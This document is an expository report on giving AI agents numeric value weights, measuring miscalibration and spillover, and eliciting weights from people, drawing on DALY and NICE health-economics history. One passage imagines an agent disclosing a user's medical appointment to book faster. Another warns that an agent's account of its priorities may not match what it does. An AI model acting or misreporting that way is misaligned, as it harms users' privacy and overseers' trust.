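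Luo and colleagues tested steering by lowering the weight on helpfulness relative to humour from 1 to 0 in steps of 0.2. Writing the weights in the prompt produced good answers, but equal changes in weight produced uneven changes in the results, so the method did not give a usable range of compromises. Models trained to follow the weights gave a smooth range but generally scored lower. MATO gave a better range than the other methods that need no training.

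The main test in the same study covered 945 requests, each with four preferences. With the model Qwen3-8B, the share of answers that satisfied all four, as judged by GPT-4o, rose from 70% with a plain prompt to 75% with MATO. The four preferences always had equal weights, so this result measures how well the model balances preferences, not whether it follows unequal weights. MATO took 0.16 seconds per token, about three times as long as a model trained to read weights from the prompt.

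### Systems that infer the weights

In some systems, users do not set the weights. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Preference Orchestrator* that users struggle to say how honesty, helpfulness and harmlessness should balance on a given question. They train a small additional model to predict the weights from the request. To create its training examples, they take answers that people preferred, score each one on every objective with reward models, and use a formula to turn the scores into weights that add up to 1. With the formula's temperature at 1, scores of 2 for helpfulness and 1 for harmlessness become weights of 0.73 and 0.27.

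On the benchmark AlpacaEval 2, a model trained with inferred weights beat GPT-4o's answers 47.3% of the time, compared with 41.4% for a model trained with equal weights. The inferred weights measure how well a preferred answer scored on each objective, not how much of one objective a person would give up for another. Almost any answer to a harmless question scores well on harmlessness, so the method can give harmlessness a large weight on the questions where it matters least. No user stated a weight in this benchmark, so the higher win rate does not show that the model did what any particular user wanted.

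### Miscalibration and spillover

A model can miss a requested setting in two ways. It can move too far or not far enough in the requested direction, which is miscalibration, or it can change something the user wanted left alone. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) call these unwanted changes side effects, which are a form of spillover.

The study measured miscalibration and side effects by asking models to rewrite texts. It scored each text from 0 to 1 on reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Suppose a user wants difficulty to rise by 0.4 and formality to stay the same, but the model raises both by 0.2. The steering error is the straight-line distance between the request and the result, here 0.28. Miscalibration is 0.5, because difficulty rose by only half the requested amount. The side-effect score is the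 unwanted movement divided by the total movement, 0.2 / 0.28, or 0.71.

Chang and colleagues combined 64 texts with 32 goals each, giving 2,048 requests. Median steering error was 0.452 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.429 for GPT-4.1, the best result for a single attempt. Choosing goals at random would have scored 0.770. Larger models were better calibrated, with median miscalibration falling from 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.455 for the 70B version. Side effects hardly improved, and the lowest median for a single attempt was 0.718, so the unwanted movement was about as large as the movement in the requested direction.

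Some of the miscalibration comes from the prompts, which said "slightly" or "much" and gave no numbers. Side effects have a different cause. Harder texts are often more formal, and the models tended to raise formality whenever they raised difficulty. For Llama 3.3 70B, median error was 0.404 when the requested changes in difficulty and formality went in the same direction and 0.535 when they went in opposite directions. Similarly, if caution and slowness usually go together in an agent's training examples, a setting meant to make it more careful with private data might also make it slower at tasks that involve no private data.

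More detailed prompts, including an instruction to change nothing else, did not solve the problem. Generating many answers and keeping the best one helped, but results improved slowly and took a lot of computation. Further training an 8B model on two of the attributes cut its mean steering error from 0.300 to 0.119, while its side-effect score rose from 0.147 to 0.160. The untrained model's side-effect score is misleadingly low because the model copied the original text in 13% of cases, which caused no side effects.

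Spillover becomes harder to control as the number of values grows. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (Pan, Barron and colleagues, 2026) studied it with activation steering, which changes a model's internal state while it writes. Researchers find a direction in that state that corresponds to a value, such as concern for social justice, and add some of it to the state at every step. The directions for different values overlap, so if two overlap by 0.7, adding one unit of the first also adds 0.7 units of the second.

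The correction subtracts the overlap in advance. In this example, the system adds 1.96 units of the first direction and subtracts 1.37 units of the second, so the total is 1.96 − 0.7 × 1.37 = 1 along the first direction and 0.7 × 1.96 − 1.37 = 0 along the second. With more values, the same calculation uses a table of all the overlaps.

Pan and colleagues tried this on 200 climate questions with a 3B model and four values: accuracy, technology and economics, social justice, and ethics towards future generations. A judge model compared each steered answer with an unsteered one. Without the correction, the steered answer put more emphasis on the intended value 55.2% of the time and on the other values 49.4% of the time, a net effect of about 6 points. With the correction, the figures were 56.8% and 42.9%, a net effect of about 14 points.

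Most of that improvement came from reducing emphasis on the other values, and the average does not show that the correction failed to raise one of the intended values. When that value was ethics towards future generations, the corrected answers put more emphasis on it only 48.8% of the time, slightly worse than no steering. The net effect was still positive because emphasis on the other values fell further. On an 8B model, the same correction raised the net effect only from 1.0 to 3.4 points.

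Telling the 3B model to emphasise a value had a net effect of about 17 points, not significantly different from that of corrected steering. The two methods combined had a net effect of about 28 points. But the strength of the plain instruction varied by a factor of two between natural wordings, and an instruction has no explicit weight to adjust. The main experiments steered one value at a time, so they tested a weighting of 100/0 rather than a split such as 70/30.

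### From text to actions

These experiments all score text, and most use models that are small or several generations old. They cannot show how a current frontier model would apply a weight, or whether an agent that writes cautiously also acts cautiously when it has a deadline and access to email.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts, 2026) tests this more directly. Three open models from 2026, with 27 to 31 billion parameters, played three economic games against a scripted partner. Players contribute to a shared fund in one game, contribute to prevent a shared loss in another, and draw on a resource that can run out in the third. Choices affect the model's own earnings, its partner's earnings, the gap between the two, and an environmental score.

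Each model received one of 24 sets of priorities, such as caring only about the environment or equally about money and equality. The researchers had a numeric target for 23 of these but described the priorities to the model in words. They then looked for the weights that best explained its choices, allowing for short-sighted planning, random mistakes and a tendency to repeat moves.

The models followed extreme priorities fairly well. When all the weight was supposed to be on money, the estimated weight averaged 0.984, and when none was, it averaged 0.085. The middle of the scale was much less distinct:

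| Intended weight on money | Average estimated weight |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.085 |
| 1/3 | 0.471 |
| 1/2 | 0.484 |
| 1 | 0.984 |

When the intended weights differed by 17 percentage points, the estimated weights differed by only about one point on average. These averages combine sets of priorities that differ in other ways, so some individual pairs may have been easier to tell apart. The correlation between intended and estimated weights was still between 0.87 and 0.92 in the three games. A deployer who looked only at the correlation would conclude that adjusting the weight works, even though weights of a third and a half give nearly the same average result.

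The model's tradeoffs also depended on the task. When it was instructed to give weight only to the environment, the estimated environmental weight was 0.985 in the game about a shared loss but 0.423 in the game about a limited resource.

Abels and colleagues also had the models play without any assigned priorities and compared their play with their answers to standard one-off choice tests. The models valued their own and their partner's earnings about equally in the tests, but gave almost all the weight to their own earnings in the games. A deployer therefore cannot rely on a questionnaire to find out how an agent will trade off values when it acts.

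Turning a weight into words can lose information before the prompt reaches the model. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), a study of negotiating agents, the software labels a preference "critical" if its weight is above 0.6, "important" if it is above 0.3, and "flexible" if it is lower. A slider between two values that used those cut-offs would produce only a few distinct prompts. Settings of 60/40, 50/50 and 40/60 would all label both values "important", while 70/30 would label one "critical" and the other "flexible".

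### What a deployer would have to measure

Before trusting a setting of 70/30, a deployer has to work out what behaviour it should produce. Take the company that trades staff time against exposed customer records, on scales of 10 hours and 100 records. Each setting implies a rate at which the agent should stop accepting the trade:

| Weight on privacy / time | Most records the agent should expose to save an hour |
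|---|---|
| 50/50 | 10 |
| 60/40 | 6.7 |
| 70/30 | 4.3 |
| 80/20 | 2.5 |

The deployer can then give the agent realistic tasks with invented records, in which saving an hour exposes 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 records, and note where the agent stops accepting the trade. The deployer should count the records the agent actually sends, since the agent's description of its priorities may not match what it does. If an agent set to 70/30 keeps accepting trades up to 9 records an hour, it is acting as if the setting were about 53/47. The tasks should also include intermediate compromises, although a method that maximises a weighted sum will never choose some of them at any weight.

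The test has to cover several settings of the weight, because a model can follow the extreme settings correctly and confuse those in between. It also has to use cases where the values really conflict, otherwise every setting will appear to work. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) chooses such cases by taking 12 pairs of opposed values, such as power and universalism, from an established psychological theory. A company would more likely take such cases from its own records of difficult decisions.

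The deployer should repeat each task with different wording, option order and units. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) reports an experiment with simulated hotel bookings in which paraphrasing the prompt, switching the order of the options and changing the currency all affected how much a model would pay for a room's features. If the privacy agent's stopping point ranges from 3 to 12 records an hour depending on the phrasing, the difference between 60/40 and 70/30 has no practical meaning.

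To detect spillover, the deployer also needs to record what was supposed to stay the same at every setting, such as accuracy, completed tasks, refusals and cost. If one setting beats another on both time and privacy, the dial is partly controlling the model's competence. The results apply only to the tested combination of model, prompt and generation settings, so the deployer has to repeat the test when any of these changes.

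Alternatively, the model can score each option on each criterion, and ordinary software can apply the weights and pick the option with the best total. The software follows the 70/30 weighting exactly, but the result depends on how accurate the scores are. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) describes an earlier system of this type, in which standard models agreed only moderately with expert ratings and additional training brought open models close to expert level. A company could check the scores directly, for example by comparing the number of records the model predicted it would expose with the number it exposed.

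## Whether people can state weights that reflect their values

A model that exactly followed a user's stated 70/30 weighting would still serve the user badly if those weights did not reflect the user's values. Health researchers have asked people for weights since the 1970s, and the answers go wrong in three ways.

People can contradict themselves, like the user whose answers about a medical appointment, an hour's delay and £20 formed a cycle. Showing people their conflicting answers may be enough to resolve the contradiction.

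Answers can also depend on the wording of the question. Suppose managers answer two surveys. Asked how many exposed records they would accept to save 10 hours, they say 50. Asked how many hours they would spend to protect 50 records, they say 2. An hour is worth 5 records by the first answer and 25 by the second. Repeating either survey would not resolve the discrepancy, because the managers could give the same answer each time.

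An average can also hide disagreement. If half the managers would accept 2 records an hour and the other half 18, the mean is 10, a rate that none of them supports. This problem arises when a deployer sets one default for everybody, but not when users set their own sliders.

### The person trade-off question

Health researchers often use the person trade-off to find out how much weight people give to different patients. The researcher describes two groups of patients and tells the respondent that the health system can afford to treat only one. The researcher then changes the size of one group until the respondent no longer minds which group is treated. Suppose every patient would gain the same amount of health. If the respondent thinks treating 150 mildly ill patients is as good as treating 100 severely ill ones, a gain for a severely ill patient has 150/100, or 1.5, times the weight of a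 gain for a mildly ill one.

The question asks for an amount, as swing weighting does, rather than a vague rating of importance. It also asks respondents to decide for other people. The time trade-off, another common method, instead asks people how many years of their own life they would give up to avoid a health problem. The two methods can give different results even for the same person.

### How the DALY weights reconciled conflicting answers

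The disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which the World Bank and the World Health Organization promoted in the 1990s, measures healthy years lost to illness and early death. Every condition has a disability weight from 0 (full health) to 1 (as bad as death). Ten years with a condition weighted at 0.6 count as six healthy years lost.

Panels of health experts set the original weights by person trade-off. According to *The burden of disease and injury in the United States 1996*, they did the full exercise for 22 conditions. The exercise asked about each condition in two forms, both of which used healthy people as the comparison:

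- **Extending lives:** how many people with the condition would need to live longer for this to be as good as extending the lives of 1,000 healthy people?
- **Curing the condition:** how many people would need a cure for this to be as good as extending the lives of 1,000 healthy people?

If *A* is the answer to the question about extending lives and *B* is the answer to the question about cures, each gives a disability weight:

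weight = 1 − 1,000/*A*

weight = 1,000/*B*

Suppose a panel member says that curing 5,000 people of blindness is as good as extending the lives of 1,000 healthy people, which gives blindness a weight of 0.2. To get the same weight from the question about extending lives, the panel member must also accept that extending the lives of 1,250 blind people is only as good as extending the lives of 1,000 healthy people.

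Many people would answer 1,000, because they think a blind person has the same claim to a longer life as anyone else. But that answer gives blindness a weight of 0, so no number of cures could match extending the lives of 1,000 healthy people. The formulas cannot represent the values of someone who believes both that blind people's lives count equally and that curing blindness is worth something.

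The procedure required panel members to change their answers until the two weights agreed. Arnesen and Nord objected in *The value of DALY life* (1999) that this forced people to give answers that violated their ethical beliefs and devalued the lives of disabled people. The questions address different issues, so they considered the reconciled weights artefacts of the method.

In a published reply, Essink-Bot and colleagues, who coordinated a European project on disability weights, agreed that these were "simply different questions" and need not produce the same values. But they denied that the DALY treats disabled people's lives as worth less. They argued that a disability weight is meant to describe how severe a condition is, and that without one, preventing or curing a disability would count as no benefit. That is a good reason to have a weight for blindness, but it does not justify getting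 the weight from a question about whose life to extend. Arnesen and Nord also pointed to a 1997 paper by two of the DALY's developers, which reported that people preferred, "after appropriate deliberation", to extend the lives of healthy individuals.

The two sides also disagreed about how panel members had experienced the procedure. Arnesen and Nord surveyed the other 11 visiting participants at a training workshop in Rotterdam in 1998, and reported that all six visiting national teams had problems with the method. Essink-Bot and colleagues, who were also at the workshop, complained that the survey had left them out. Arnesen and Nord replied that the organisers could hardly judge what it was like to take part. The survey was small and run by critics of the method, but Arnesen and Nord add that Christopher Murray, one of the DALY's developers, later accepted that the questions were a mistake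 and proposed a new approach.

*Trading people versus trading time* reports an experiment in which researchers interviewed 64 members of the public without making them reconcile their answers. The researchers randomly assigned them to three versions of the person trade-off. One group of 22 had to say how many people with paraplegia doctors would need to save for this to be as good as saving 100 healthy people. The median answer was 100, and at least half the group gave exactly that number. Another group of 22 had to say how many people doctors would need to save from paraplegia by curing a spinal injury for this to be as good as saving 100 healthy lives. Their median answer was 135.

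Under the DALY formulas, the first answer gives paraplegia a disability weight of 0 and the second gives it 0.74. To be consistent with the second answer, the first group would have had to say about 386. The gap shows how much the result depends on the question, though it does not prove that any one person was inconsistent, because the two groups were made up of different people.

The same people had answered time trade-off questions about their own lives. The researchers predicted from those answers that the first group would treat saving 130 people with paraplegia as equal to saving 100 healthy people. The respondents would have given up some of their own lifespan to avoid paraplegia, but most would not value another person's life less because of it. A setting that an agent learns from its user's choices about their own privacy could therefore be a poor guide to how the user wants it to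 treat a colleague's privacy.

The people who answered the question about cures also disagreed widely with one another. The middle half of their answers ran from 100 to 3,250, which corresponds to disability weights from 1 down to 0.03, so the median of 0.74 is a poor guide to what a typical member of that group believed.

Later work on the DALY used simpler questions. *Disability weights for environmental noise-related health states* describes a shift after 2010 from expert panels to samples of the public, and from trade-offs to paired comparisons, in which people only say which of two conditions is worse. The wording of the questions can still affect the weights. *The Peter Watson Memorial Lecture "Vision for the World"* traces the weight for blindness, which was about 0.6 in early estimates. Earlier questions had asked who was "more disabled", but a large international survey then asked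 which of two people was "less healthy". Many respondents thought that blind people were perfectly healthy and just could not see, and the weight fell to 0.195. The World Health Organization later raised it to 0.338.

Ten years of blindness therefore counted as 6 healthy years lost, then 1.95, then 3.38. The wording was probably not the only cause, because the method and the respondents also changed. But the lecture's explanation is plausible, and it applies directly to a control for an AI agent. The same user could set a slider labelled "privacy" differently from one labelled "secrecy", even if both had the same effect.

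### What surveys on severe illness found

When NICE introduced its severity modifier in 2022, it took the multipliers of 1.2 and 1.7 from an analysis of its own past decisions, not from a survey of the public. *Understanding societal preferences for priority by disease severity in England & Wales* (Hayes, Radu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the public would choose similar numbers. The drug industry's trade association paid for the study, and a journal version with the same title appeared in *Value in Health* in June 2026.

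The researchers, from the Office of Health Economics, recruited 997 adults online, and 990 completed the main tasks. The sample matched the population fairly well on age and sex, but 61% had higher education, compared with 34% of the population.

Each person trade-off task began with two groups of 100 patients aged 45. Patients in the less severe group would lose 20% of their expected future health, and those in the other group would lose between 30% and 95%. Treatment gave every patient the same benefit of two QALYs. After each choice, the survey increased the number of patients in the group the respondent had not chosen, up to 1,000, until the respondent had no preference. Each respondent repeated this for six levels of severity.

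| Share of expected health lost | Median weight | Mean weight | NICE's multiplier for that share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.13 | 1.53 | 1 |
| 50% | 1.56 | 2.22 | 1 |
| 65% | 1.75 | 2.44 | 1 |
| 75% | 1.75 | 2.56 | 1 |
| 85% | 1.75 | 2.53 | 1.2 |
| 95% | 1.61 | 2.55 | 1.7 |

The median weight rises with the share of expected health that patients lose, up to 65%, stays level up to 85%, and then falls. In a separate task, respondents said on average that a condition becomes "severe" at a loss of 48% and "very severe" at 64%. NICE's multipliers start at 85% and 95%, although a patient can also qualify by losing a large enough number of QALYs. NICE gives less weight to later health losses and the survey did not, so the comparison is inexact. Even so, respondents cared about severity at losses well below NICE's 85% threshold.

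The mean is higher than the median because a minority of respondents gave very high weights, a few of them near the survey's limit of 10. At the highest level of severity, half of the 990 respondents gave a weight of 1.61 or less, but the mean was 2.55. With a threshold of £25,000 per QALY, the health system could pay up to £40,250 for each QALY gained by these patients if it used the median, and up to £63,750 if it used the mean.

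Hayes, Radu and colleagues prefer the median because extreme responses strongly affect the mean. Some of those responses may be protests against having to choose, although only 10 people picked the maximum in every task and 15 refused to trade in any task. Leaving out either group hardly changed the medians. The case for the median is weaker if the high answers are sincere, because the median does not reflect how strongly people feel. A health system that chooses either average is deciding whose views to count and how much, and it cannot settle that question from the survey results.

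Some respondents may also have contradicted themselves. When asked about general statements, 60% agreed that the NHS should be willing to spend more on patients with more severe conditions. But 65% agreed that a health system should produce as much health as possible, regardless of who receives it, so at least 25% must have agreed with both. The two views are compatible if severely ill patients have more health to gain from treatment, so this overlap is only weak evidence of inconsistency. Hayes, Radu and colleagues read the answers as support for giving severity some priority, within limits.

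The order of the questions also affected people's answers. In pilot interviews that began with mild conditions, many people had reached the highest possible weight by the time they were asked about moderate ones. In the final survey, the most severe condition came first and each later one was milder, so people tended not to give a condition a higher weight than the one before it. The researchers consider the opposite order "equally valid" and expect that it would have produced higher weights. They also tried a random order, but people still based their answers on what they remembered of earlier ones.

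The median may have fallen at 95% because a gain of two QALYs looked too small to matter to someone who has lost nearly everything, or because some respondents thought these patients would remain in very poor health after treatment. Haste also seems to have contributed, since without the fastest 5% of respondents the median fell only from 1.80 at 85% to 1.75 at 95%. The mean did not fall at all, so the survey is better evidence that concern for severity levels off than that it declines.

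Other surveys support counting severity but disagree about how much. *Does the Public Prefer Health Gain for Cancer Patients?*, a systematic review, reports that most of 19 earlier studies found public support for giving priority to severe illness, although the values were "highly sensitive to experimental design". Hayes, Radu and colleagues describe a 2014 review by Nord and Johansen, which found that a unit of health for a severely ill person was worth, on average, two to three units for someone less ill. Individual estimates ranged from below 1 to over 100, so someone choosing a single multiplier could find a study to support almost any number in that range.

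### Extra weight at the end of life

In 2009 NICE began to allow extra weight for treatments that extend the lives of people close to death. It could recommend such a treatment at up to £50,000 per QALY, well above its usual range. The justification rested partly on a claim about what the public wanted, for which there was little evidence at the time.

Linley and Hughes (2013), in *Societal views on NICE, cancer drugs fund and value-based pricing criteria*, surveyed 4,118 adults in Great Britain about possible grounds for giving some patients priority. Respondents had to divide a fixed budget between different types of patient. They showed little support for the Cancer Drugs Fund, a separate budget for cancer medicines in England, but broad support for a proposed system that would have linked a drug's price to its value. Hughes told Medical Xpress (2012) that singling out cancer "seems to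 be unfair" when patients with equally distressing conditions had no such fund. Linley and Hughes warn that policies based on perceived rather than actual public values could misallocate resources and harm the population's health.

Later research for NICE also cast doubt on public support for an end-of-life premium. People's choices depended more on how much a treatment would help than on how soon the patient would otherwise die. But researchers could not be sure how much such findings depended on the survey questions. *Valuing health at the end of life* (Shah, Tsuchiya and Wailoo, 2019) is a report for NICE's Decision Support Unit on framing effects and study design in these surveys.

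In 2013 the health economist Richard Cookson examined a long list of possible justifications for the end-of-life premium and concluded that none gave it a coherent ethical basis. The premium normally applied to patients with less than two years to live, so a patient in fairly good health with 23 months left could qualify, while someone facing decades of severe pain could not. If the extra weight is meant for patients who are badly off, the second patient has at least as strong a claim.

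Support in surveys would not have answered this objection, because people can agree on a weight, state it consistently and still have no good reason for it. A deployer who finds that most users want an agent to favour urgent messages over sensitive ones should still ask why, because the reason determines which messages ought to count as urgent. NICE dropped the end-of-life rule when it introduced the severity modifier, which also covers people with a poor quality of life.

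### What happens when people set the sliders

In health surveys, people state weights for a policy that somebody else will carry out. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* let people adjust the weights behind a social media feed themselves and see the effect at once. A language model scored each post from 0 to 6 on 19 values, such as caring, tradition and achievement. People set the weight of each value with a slider from −1 to 1, and the system ranked the feed by the weighted sum of each post's scores.

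In the main experiment with sliders, 250 people set sliders to build a feed that matched their values. Some could change only one slider, others up to two, three, four or five, and one group could change all 19. They then saw two unlabelled feeds side by side, both made from new posts from their own accounts, one using their weights and the other using the platform's normal ranking. Each person tried four times to pick out the feed that used their weights.

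People who had changed one slider were right 72.6% of the time, and those who had changed several were right 61.5% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. If people guessed whenever they didn't recognise their feed, they recognised it in about 45% of trials after changing one slider and about 23% after changing several. The drop was statistically significant (p = 0.02), but the researchers made this comparison only after looking at the results. Their planned test for a steady decline as people changed more sliders found no significant trend (p = 0.14).

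People in the experiment could often see the sliders' effect, but this does not mean they had chosen the right weights, because someone can recognise a feed and still dislike it. The comparison feed was also very different, so the experiment did not test whether anyone could tell a weight of 0.5 from one of 0.75.

Some values were much easier to recognise than others. In an earlier experiment with 141 people, the system ranked each feed by a single value that the person had rated highly in a questionnaire. People picked the right feed 89.7% of the time when the value was caring, but only 47.1% of the time when it was avoiding upsetting or harming others, which is no better than guessing. Users who cannot tell whether a control has any effect have little chance of correcting a bad setting.

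The researchers also compared the slider settings with the questionnaire for the 47 people who could change all 19 sliders. The correlation averaged 0.39 and was positive for 93.6% of them. A correlation of 0.39 accounts for only about 15% of the variation in the settings. Some of the gap is reasonable, since a person may value tradition highly and still not want to read about it online. But the gap means a developer should not set an agent's sliders from a general values questionnaire and assume the user would agree.

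Most users did not set the sliders at random. They tended to raise values that psychologists consider compatible, such as caring and equality, and to avoid raising conflicting values together. But the researchers acknowledge that independent sliders masked conflicts between values, because users could raise every value they liked without having to choose between them.

Only the ratios between the weights affect the order of the feed, so moving every slider from 0.25 to 1 does not change the order. If a user sets tradition to 1 and personal security to 0.25, a post needs four times as high a score on security to rank as high as one on tradition, but the interface does not show this. A person trade-off question would at least present the exchange directly.

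Giving people fewer sliders did not make the task feel significantly easier. Some people who could change only a few sliders were frustrated that they had to leave out values they cared about, and some who could change all 19 felt overwhelmed.

### Sliders, prompts and learned preferences

*Steerable Chatbots* (Bo, Passarella-Ward and colleagues, 2026) tested three ways to set a preference in a chatbot without describing it in a prompt. All three used activation steering, which adjusts the model's internal state. In the paper's example, a user asks where to eat dinner. A setting of +100 steers the answer towards luxury, such as Michelin-starred restaurants, while −100 steers it towards casual chains.

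The three versions differ in how they arrive at the number:

| Version | How it sets the preference |
|---|---|
| Select | The user moves a slider and can change it at any time |
| Calibrate | The user chooses between sample answers before the conversation, until the setting settles down |
| Learn | The system adjusts the setting from the tone of the user's replies, without asking |

Fourteen people compared these versions with a chatbot they could control only by writing prompts. The tasks involved everyday planning, and the chatbot had no prior information about the user. The results suggested that steering could match people's underlying preferences better than prompting alone. Participants disagreed about how much control they wanted, how long a setting should last and how openly the system should show what it was doing.

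Fourteen people are too few to show which version is best. Bo and colleagues needed access to the models' internal state, so they tested the steering on open models with 1.6 to 9 billion parameters. A prompt might work much better with a leading model of late 2026. The settings also covered one preference at a time, such as budget versus luxury, so no one had to say how much privacy, for example, they would give up for speed.

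The differences between the versions still matter for an agent making such tradeoffs. A slider is quick to change, but the user has to guess what a number will do. A system that learns from replies takes no effort from the user, but it can misinterpret them. Suppose an agent reveals a user's medical appointment to book a meeting quickly, and the user, unaware of this, thanks it for the quick booking. The agent might learn to value speed more. The calibrated version is more like a person trade-off because it finds the setting through a series of concrete choices. It would suit privacy well if each sample answer showed what the agent would disclose.

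### Weights that people form while answering

Most people have never considered how many hours a customer record is worth, so they have no number ready when asked. Psychologists such as Paul Slovic have argued that people often construct preferences while answering. On this view, a survey often has no existing number to measure, even imperfectly. A weight can still be useful if people form it through a good process, just as a jury's verdict can be sound although no juror had an opinion before the trial.

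Supporters of this view can point to evidence that better preparation improves the answers. Before their main survey, Hayes, Radu and colleagues interviewed 24 people in two rounds and found that many confused QALYs with years of life or with quality of life. They replaced the term with "units of future health", added diagrams and stated the patients' ages, because people were guessing them. In the main survey, excluding the 6.5% of respondents who failed a comprehension check raised the median weight at a 75% loss of health from 1.75 to 1.85, apparently because misunderstanding had lowered it.

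EEPRU, a British research unit that studies methods of health economic evaluation, reviewed the four most common techniques for weighting severity and held a workshop with 14 experts from universities, think tanks, NICE and the health department to work out what a good process would include. The experts wanted representative samples, checks on data quality, tasks that people can understand, and interviews to confirm that the weights reflect respondents' preferences. They thought three techniques were promising, including the person trade-off, and advised NICE not to insist on any one of them. NICE plans a large survey of its own, which will draw on a public dialogue it has already held.

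The DALY panels are the hardest case for this view. They had trained facilitators, time to deliberate and a consistency check, which all seem like parts of a good process. But the check assumed that two different moral questions must have the same answer, and panel members could not reject that assumption. A process can produce consistent numbers by pressuring the people who answer. It would have been better to show panel members the conflict between their answers, let them explain it, and allow them to keep both answers if they had a reason.

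Even a good process may not produce a single weight. Hayes, Radu and colleagues considered two ways of ordering their questions equally valid but expected one to produce higher weights. If two careful methods give weights of 1.6 and 2.2, the result should be reported as a range, and a health system that writes 1.7 into its rules has chosen a value within that range.

A range is often enough to make a decision. The company's choice between options A and B depends on whether the manager's rate is above or below 7.5 exposed records an hour. If two ways of asking the manager produce rates of 3 and 6 records an hour, the agent should choose B, because both are below 7.5. If they produce rates of 5 and 10, which fall on either side of 7.5, the agent should show the manager both options and ask which to choose.

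## What citizens' panels have told NICE about weighting values

A careful survey can narrow a weight to a range, but somebody still has to pick a number within it. NICE does not believe its experts should make such choices alone. Its chairman, Michael Rawlins, wrote in a foreword to the NICE Citizens Council's *Quality Adjusted Life Years (QALYs) and the severity of illness* (2008) that its experts are qualified to make scientific judgements but have "no special legitimacy to impose their own social values" on patients and taxpayers. NICE has therefore asked panels of ordinary people for advice, through the Citizens Council from 2002 and later through a programme called NICE Listens.

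### How the Citizens Council worked

NICE recruited the Council's 30 members to reflect the make-up of the population. They served for three years, with a third leaving each year, and spoke for themselves, not for any group. *Patient and public involvement* compares such people to a criminal jury. Doctors, manufacturers and patient groups have a stake in the result, whereas members of the public can act as neutral arbiters if they arrive without a fixed position.

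NICE set the questions, which usually came from problems its advisory bodies had met, according to Haslam (2016) in *The NICE Citizens Council and the role of social value judgements*. Meetings lasted two or three days. Members heard from experts, questioned them and debated in small groups and all together. NICE then published a report for public comment, and its Board decided how to use the findings. The Council had no say over individual treatments. Its advice fed mainly into *Social Value Judgements*, a set of principles for NICE's committees first published in 2005.

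Researchers evaluated the first four meetings in the book *Citizens at the Centre* (2006). Its chapter *Better by design?* argues that people do not deliberate spontaneously just because they are in a room together, and that members, organisers and facilitators have to work at it. After the first meeting, NICE and the facilitators changed the types of session, the balance between them and the style of facilitation. The researchers, who worked from transcripts of video recordings, found encouraging results at the second and third meetings. They had also given NICE substantial feedback between those two meetings, so they helped shape what they were evaluating.

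Before the fourth meeting, NICE drew lots to replace ten panel members because it worried that people would lose their ordinary perspective as they learned more about health policy. This is a problem for any panel on a technical subject, because members need to understand the question but are there partly because they are not experts.

### Severity and the QALY, 2008

In January 2008, NICE asked the Council whether its committees should take the severity of a disease into account. If so, they could either take it "into consideration" alongside the other evidence or build it into the QALY as a weight. The briefing paper gave an example with four treatments:

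| Treatment | Quality of life before | Quality of life after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| D | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

D ranks first on the size of the gain alone, followed by C, with A and B tied. Someone who cares about severity might prefer A to both B and C, because A's patients start in the worst health. A overtakes C only if a gain for A's patients counts more than 1.5 times as much as the same gain for C's, and it overtakes D only if the gain counts more than twice as much. A weighted QALY would fix that number in advance, while the other approach would leave the judgement to the committee each time.

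Twenty-six members attended. In the opening vote, 20 wanted committees to consider severity, three did not and three were undecided. Only 11 felt ready to choose a method. Five chose weighting the QALY and six chose the flexible approach. By the last day, 24 wanted committees to consider severity and two did not. All 24 opposed putting it into the QALY.

Their main reasons were that the QALY already partly accounts for severity and that another weight would make decisions harder to understand. An exercise on the first day had also made them trust the numbers less. Members filled in the questionnaire that NICE uses to measure quality of life, and a wheelchair user whom the report describes as "manifestly cheerful" received a negative score, which means a state worse than death. A technical adviser explained that the questionnaire describes populations and cannot fit every individual, but 23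 of the 26 members later voted that it needed fixing.

Members also discussed giving committees a scoring system for severity, which one of them compared to "trying to nail down jelly". They were more attracted to the idea that a rise from 0.2 to 0.3 should count for more than a rise from 0.8 to 0.9. That is a weight in principle, but they never said how large it should be. They wanted committees to explain in words how far severity had influenced each decision.

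The speakers may have influenced this result. At least five of them doubted that NICE should build severity into the QALY, or that it could do so easily, and the report records none who recommended it. The briefing paper also quoted the economist Alan Williams's warning that such weights could become "arbitrary and capricious".

NICE later moved towards fixed rules anyway. When it introduced the end-of-life premium in 2009, its chief executive, Andrew Dillon, said in the announcement that the public placed considerable value on extending life close to death. *Justice, Transparency and the Guiding Principles* cites an earlier study by the same author, which found that committees still deliberated but new decision rules left them less room for judgement. The severity modifier of 2022 multiplies QALY gains, a version of the option that all 24 Council members had rejected. NICE may have had good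 reasons to change course after 14 years, but it cannot cite the Council's support for taking severity into account as support for a multiplier.

### Total health against fair shares, 2006 and 2014

The Council had faced a more direct tradeoff in June 2006. Watts (2006), in *Inequalities in Health*, reports that NICE asked members to choose between two strategies. The first would improve the health of the whole population, even at the risk of widening the gap between social groups. The second would concentrate on the most disadvantaged people, even if the population gained only modestly overall. Ten members chose the first strategy, fifteen chose the second and one had no firm preference.

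An exercise on the first morning had suggested the opposite. Each member had three credits to divide among seven health programmes. Drug education in schools received 22 credits and sex education 20, while free smoke alarms for council houses, the only programme aimed at a particular section of the community, received 11. When the facilitators asked about motives, only five members said they had been trying to reduce inequality, while most had backed whatever they thought would work best.

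Members heard a lot of evidence before the final vote, so some may have changed their minds. They may also have applied different values to a list of programmes than to a statement of principle. An organisation that wants to turn such advice into a weight should therefore test it on concrete cases.

The majority also favoured giving up some total health for the sake of the disadvantaged without saying how much. A formula would have to specify whether a year of healthy life for disadvantaged people counts as 1.1 years for other people, or 3. The second edition of *Social Value Judgements* stated only the principle that NICE should actively consider how its guidance could reduce health inequalities, including those linked to social class.

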